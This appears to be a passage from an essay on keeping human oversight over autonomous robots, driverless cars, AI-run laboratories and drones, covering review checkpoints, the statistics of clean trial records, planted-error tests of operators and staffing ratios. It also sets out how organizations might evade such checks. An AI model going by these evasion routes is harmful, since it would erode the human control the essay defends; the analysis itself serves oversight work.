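Stopping is not always safe, and people are sometimes too slow to intervene. A Patriot crew that holds fire during a missile attack may die. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, describes a heating technique that passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Nobody could stop it in time, so engineers have to limit the available energy in advance.

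People should keep a veto wherever they can use it, but nobody should count it as a safeguard before measuring how often it works.

### Six points at which to check

An organization could apply Green's burden of proof each time it reduces what a person can see, decide or stop. Whoever reviews the change needs the power to refuse it and should not benefit from approving it.

| Checkpoint | Trigger | Evidence | Reviewer | Way back |
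|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing operators' data | Recordings go to a new training purpose | Source, instructions and consent; a search for mistakes that operators missed | Data auditor and an operators' representative | Keep the old policy; retrain without the recordings |
| Removing direct control | First run with nobody at the controls | Clean trials in ordinary and rare conditions; tests of human takeovers | Independent safety assessor | Keep the controls and the trained operators |
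| Raising the operator ratio | Any ratio above the tested maximum | Peak-demand test; planted errors | Safety manager with no staffing budget to protect | Call in reserve staff |
| Letting the machine decide when to ask | End of continuous watching, or a new threshold | Random check of runs with no request | Auditor who picks the runs | Restore the old threshold |
| Removing the link or veto | Nobody could stop the machine in time | Tests without a link; limits on time, area and targets | Regulator; for weapons, a commander and a lawyer from outside the unit | Halt further launches |
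| After a serious incident | A death, a serious injury or a set number of dangerous violations | Cause, repair and tests on new cases | Regulator or outside investigator | Return at once to the last approved stage |

The data checkpoint comes first because engineers cannot easily remove one person's recordings from a trained policy. It takes some staff time, mostly to look through a sample of runs and record operators' reasons. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that developers compare users' approvals with an independent measure of how well those users reviewed. A company could evade the checkpoint by putting blanket consent into its employment contracts or calling the new training "quality improvement". The reviewer should therefore ask which part of the operators' work the trained software will take over.

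Before a company removes direct control, it has to pay for both the software and the driver, perhaps for months. It will be tempted to shorten this period by testing on easy routes, so the reviewer should agree on the routes and the pass mark before the trials begin.

Keeping the number of machines per operator low means paying more operators. A company could make its ratio look better by averaging it over the day, or by counting supervisors and people on breaks, so the limit should apply at the busiest moment and count only people who are free to act.

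A company can easily restore an old threshold for requesting help by changing a software setting, but operators then have to answer more unnecessary calls. The company could also raise the threshold in steps too small to look like a change, so the auditor should measure each change from the last approved setting. A falling intervention rate is too ambiguous to serve as evidence here.

Removing the link is the hardest step to reverse. Once a drone is out of contact, its commander can only hold back the next one, so the drone itself has to break off the attack when it reaches the limits set before launch. The reviewer should ask whether a fiber-optic drone could do the same job while letting a person veto the attack. Soldiers may die if approval is refused, which is a serious reason to allow some attacks on fixed military targets without a link. A unit could also evade the check by keeping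 a stop button that depends on a link the enemy usually jams. To detect this, the reviewer can ask on what share of flights a stop command would have arrived in time.

A company should not be the only one to decide whether its machines keep running after an incident. When Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman proposes a system like the penalty points that human drivers get, in which enough violations would force a company to suspend its cars or avoid certain conditions. By his rough estimate, Waymo's cars were breaking school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers.

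Suspending every car could cause more crashes than it prevents, if Waymo's figures on serious crashes are roughly right. A ban limited to bus routes at school hours would keep most of the benefit. Companies may also try to avoid a suspension by classifying a serious event as minor, as Cruise initially did in 2023. The trigger for a suspension should therefore be a fact outsiders can establish, such as an injury or a violation recorded on camera.

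### How much a clean record proves

Several of these checkpoints rely on trials in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a machine fails in a share *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, known as the 95 percent upper bound:

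(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the machine could still be failing once in 100. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

*Safe-SDL* would let a laboratory stop continuous monitoring, within strict limits, after "typically hundreds of successful operations" without an incident. Hundreds may be enough for moving water between tubes, but they are far too few for a reaction that could explode.

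Good machines can also fail such a test. A machine that fails once in 10,000 trials has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3,000. Its maker may reasonably want to try again, but retries also help bad machines. A machine that fails once in 1,000 trials has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, but over 14 attempts it has a better than even chance of doing so at least once. The reviewer therefore needs to see every attempt.

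The result applies only to the software version the company tested. Koopman points out that if Waymo's school bus violations were new in the fall of 2025, its earlier safe miles came from different software and did not predict them. Engineers can run old recordings through each new version to see where its decisions differ. This check is useful and inexpensive, but a recording cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the new decisions.

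Changed conditions similarly weaken the result. Three thousand trips along one dry street in one week are not really independent, and they provide little evidence about driving in snow. Rare situations need their own tests even if the route is varied. If one trip in 100 passes a stopped school bus, 3,000 trips include only 30 such encounters. Even if the car handles all 30 correctly, its failure rate in that situation could still be nearly one in ten.

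Someone also has to recognize a failure when it happens. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated chemistry system that produced an unwanted by-product along with the intended compound. The two had the same mass, so the usual instrument could not distinguish them, and the system continued with the next reactions. A reviewer relying on the system's log would have counted the run as a success.

An army has to use exercises, simulation and recorded footage to test drones that select their own targets, because it cannot run 3,000 live trials among civilians. These tests can show that the software is unfit, but they are much weaker evidence that it is safe in a town its developers have never seen.

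### Planting errors to test attention

Airports already test human overseers in a way that remote operations centers could copy. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system reveals that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of these images. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

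Planted targets can also make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters, with each target present in about a tenth of ordinary trials. In one experiment, adding trials with planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.7 to 74.4 percent. This worked even without feedback, probably because the targets no longer seemed so rare. In another experiment, the researchers planted only one of the two letters, and detection of the other did not improve. An operations center that plants only blocked sidewalks may therefore not make its operators any better at noticing a trapped pedestrian.

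Finding letters is much simpler than supervising robots, and planting errors for staff to catch may not be the best use of their time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. A second reviewer may be the better choice for rare, dangerous decisions.

Planted errors must also look real. In the airport study, 51 screeners rated 600 of the test images, and the results suggest that about a third of such images had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

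People can also score well on a test while the system they work in fails. In 2015, ABC News reported that US airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests. Roth, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general at the time, said the tests covered the whole checkpoint and had exposed failures in technology and procedures as well as human error. The result therefore can't be compared with the European airport's 88 percent, which measured only whether people spotted a picture on a screen. A robot company needs both kinds of test, because an alert operator cannot help if the stop command does not reach the robot.

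Test results can also depend on who runs the test. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, US screeners found far more prohibited items when local agency staff ran the covert tests than when outside contractors did. Record-keeping can also lapse. *GAO's Aviation Security*, an audit for the US Congress, found that some airports did not report their threat image results between 2009 and 2014. GAO traced the gaps to incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads, and the screening agency later fixed the problem.

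This kind of test would suit remote assistance for cars well, because the cars already send their requests as pictures with a question. A company could send an agent a recording of a school bus with its lights flashing and compare the agent's response with the known correct answer. The test would also work for robots. For armed drones, it should be used only in exercises, since a fake target in a live operation could lead someone to fire a real weapon.

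Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving operators who miss a planted error a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that operators may start working to improve their scores. If most operators miss the same errors, the company should change the workload or the display before blaming anyone.

### Practice, staged autonomy and safety cases

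Operators need to stay able to do the job as well as pay attention. Airline pilots can lose that ability because autopilots do much of their flying. In *FAA's Flightpath Management (2022)*, the US aviation regulator advises airlines to identify suitable times for pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, and expects every pilot to remain fully capable of doing so. This guidance is not legally binding. Recommendations on the FAA's safety website cite a NASA study that found that thinking skills, such as recognizing a failure, erode quickly without practice.

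Pilots seem to agree that manual skills can fade without regular use. *RASG-PA's Manual Flight Operations (2024)*, from a regional aviation safety group, summarizes a survey in which this was the overall view of 5,650 respondents. The survey reflects professional opinion and does not show how much practice is enough. In 2016 the FAA also could not easily determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, so any practice requirement should include a log of manual flying.

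Manual practice would suit drone pilots and robot operators who may have to take over the controls. A sidewalk robot's operator could drive it on one quiet trip each shift, though the trip would be somewhat slower and perhaps slightly more likely to involve a bump. A remote assistant who never drives a car needs to practice judging a scene without the software's suggestion. Green cites evidence that people work better with algorithms if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's answer.

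Under staged autonomy, as *Safe-SDL* describes it for laboratories, a system also drops automatically to a lower level of autonomy after a safety incident, and moves up again only after people have found the cause and verified the repair. This should work for robots and cars, which can usually stop and wait. It is harder in war, because the drone often destroys itself along with the evidence, and a commander under attack has strong reasons not to reduce its autonomy. The framework is also mostly a proposal. It draws on existing systems but does not compare accident rates in laboratories with and without staged autonomy.

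A safety case checked by an outside reviewer is best suited to cars. Such a review can fail, as it did for a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe, and that the independent adviser had signed off without properly checking their work. In a useful review of a driverless car, the reviewer would test the remote staff directly and have the power to withhold approval.

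### From five robots per operator to fifty

Suppose a delivery company has 200 sidewalk robots and 40 operators on duty, one for every five robots. It wants to cut that to four operators, one for every fifty. These figures are invented, but a real company could measure all of them.

On an ordinary day, each robot requests help 0.6 times an hour, and each request takes an operator a minute. The fleet creates 120 minutes of work an hour, which would keep four operators busy only half the time, so the plan looks reasonable on average.

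When rain triples the number of requests, the fleet creates up to 360 minutes of work an hour, but four operators can do only 240. The queue grows until only about 133 robots are still moving, few enough for the operators to keep up. The other 67 stand on the sidewalk, for about 17 minutes per request. Eight operators, one for every 25 robots, could handle the rain while busy three-quarters of the time.

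A sudden failure is worse. If a network fault stops 100 robots at once, 40 operators can clear the requests in two and a half minutes after the connection returns, but eight need more than twelve minutes and four need 25. Even with eight operators, the robots must be able to park without blocking a curb ramp.

The company must also test whether operators notice robots that go wrong without requesting help. It can do this safely by parking a robot at the depot and replacing its live video with a recording of a failure. The operator's stop command then affects nothing on the street, and the screen immediately shows that it was a test. The company could, for example, plant 200 varied errors at each staffing level.

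| Robots per operator | Planted errors caught | Real errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 of 200 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 120 of 200 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 80 of 200 | 1.2 |

The last column assumes 2,000 trips a day and one silent error per 1,000 trips, or two a day. Moving to 25 robots per operator would quadruple the number of uncaught errors, and moving to 50 would multiply it by six. The detection rates are probably too high, because frequent planted errors make operators more alert. The company should therefore keep planting errors after the change.

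Better software could make up for the lost attention. With 25 robots per operator, the company would need to cut silent errors to one in 4,000 trips to keep missed errors at 0.2 a day. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take about 12,000 trips without a silent error, which the fleet completes in six days. If people spend five minutes reviewing each recording, the check takes 1,000 hours. Using 32 fewer operators saves 256 hours per eight-hour day, so the time saved matches the review time after about four days. If the reviewers find one silent error, they need about 19,000 trips in total.

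On this evidence, the reviewer should refuse one operator per 50 robots. One per 25 would be acceptable if the software passes and the company returns to the old ratio whenever detection drops or waits exceed an agreed limit. Returning to the old ratio requires people who still know how to run the robots, so the approval should require the company to keep enough former operators on call, with regular driving practice, to make the change within a day.
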